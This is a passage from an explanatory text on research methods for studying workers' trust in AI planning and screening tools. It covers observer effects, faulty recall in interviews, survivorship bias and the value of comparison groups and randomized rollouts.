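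People may also behave differently when someone is watching. The researcher who spent 73 hours with the Norwegian clinicians wore hospital scrubs to blend in, but they knew he was studying the tool and may therefore have examined its predictions more carefully than usual.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes interviews with radiotherapy staff about an AI planning tool. The interviewers asked whether, since the tool's introduction, staff had changed how many alternative plans they prepared, how often they double-checked the AI, and how sharp their intuition felt. These questions could uncover an early loss of skill that treatment results would not show. But someone who now checks half as often may not remember how often they used to check, especially if the change was gradual. Saved plans from before and after the introduction would allow a more reliable comparison,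 at least for the number of alternatives.

Survivorship affects which systems researchers can study, as well as which users stay. Suppose 100 companies introduce planning systems, and staff trust rises at 40 of them and falls at 60. Five years later, 36 of the first group still use their system, but only 12 of the second group do. A researcher who visits all 48 remaining companies will find that trust rose at 75 percent of them, although it fell at 60 percent of the original 100. The logistics interviews concern a system that lasted for years, so they can't show how often trust grows after a company introduces a planning system.

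Without a comparison group, it is also hard to know what caused a change. The logistics experts may have come to trust the system because they learned how to use it, because it improved, or because colleagues who distrusted it moved to other jobs. The evidence from Allegheny County is stronger because the researchers had records of decisions from the 19 months before the tool was introduced. Investigations of high-risk reports rose suddenly in the month it was introduced, and the researchers found no change in policy or in the types of report that could explain the rise.

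Even that comparison is about introducing a score. A company with twenty depots could test explanations by adding them to the same tool at a few depots at a time, in random order.
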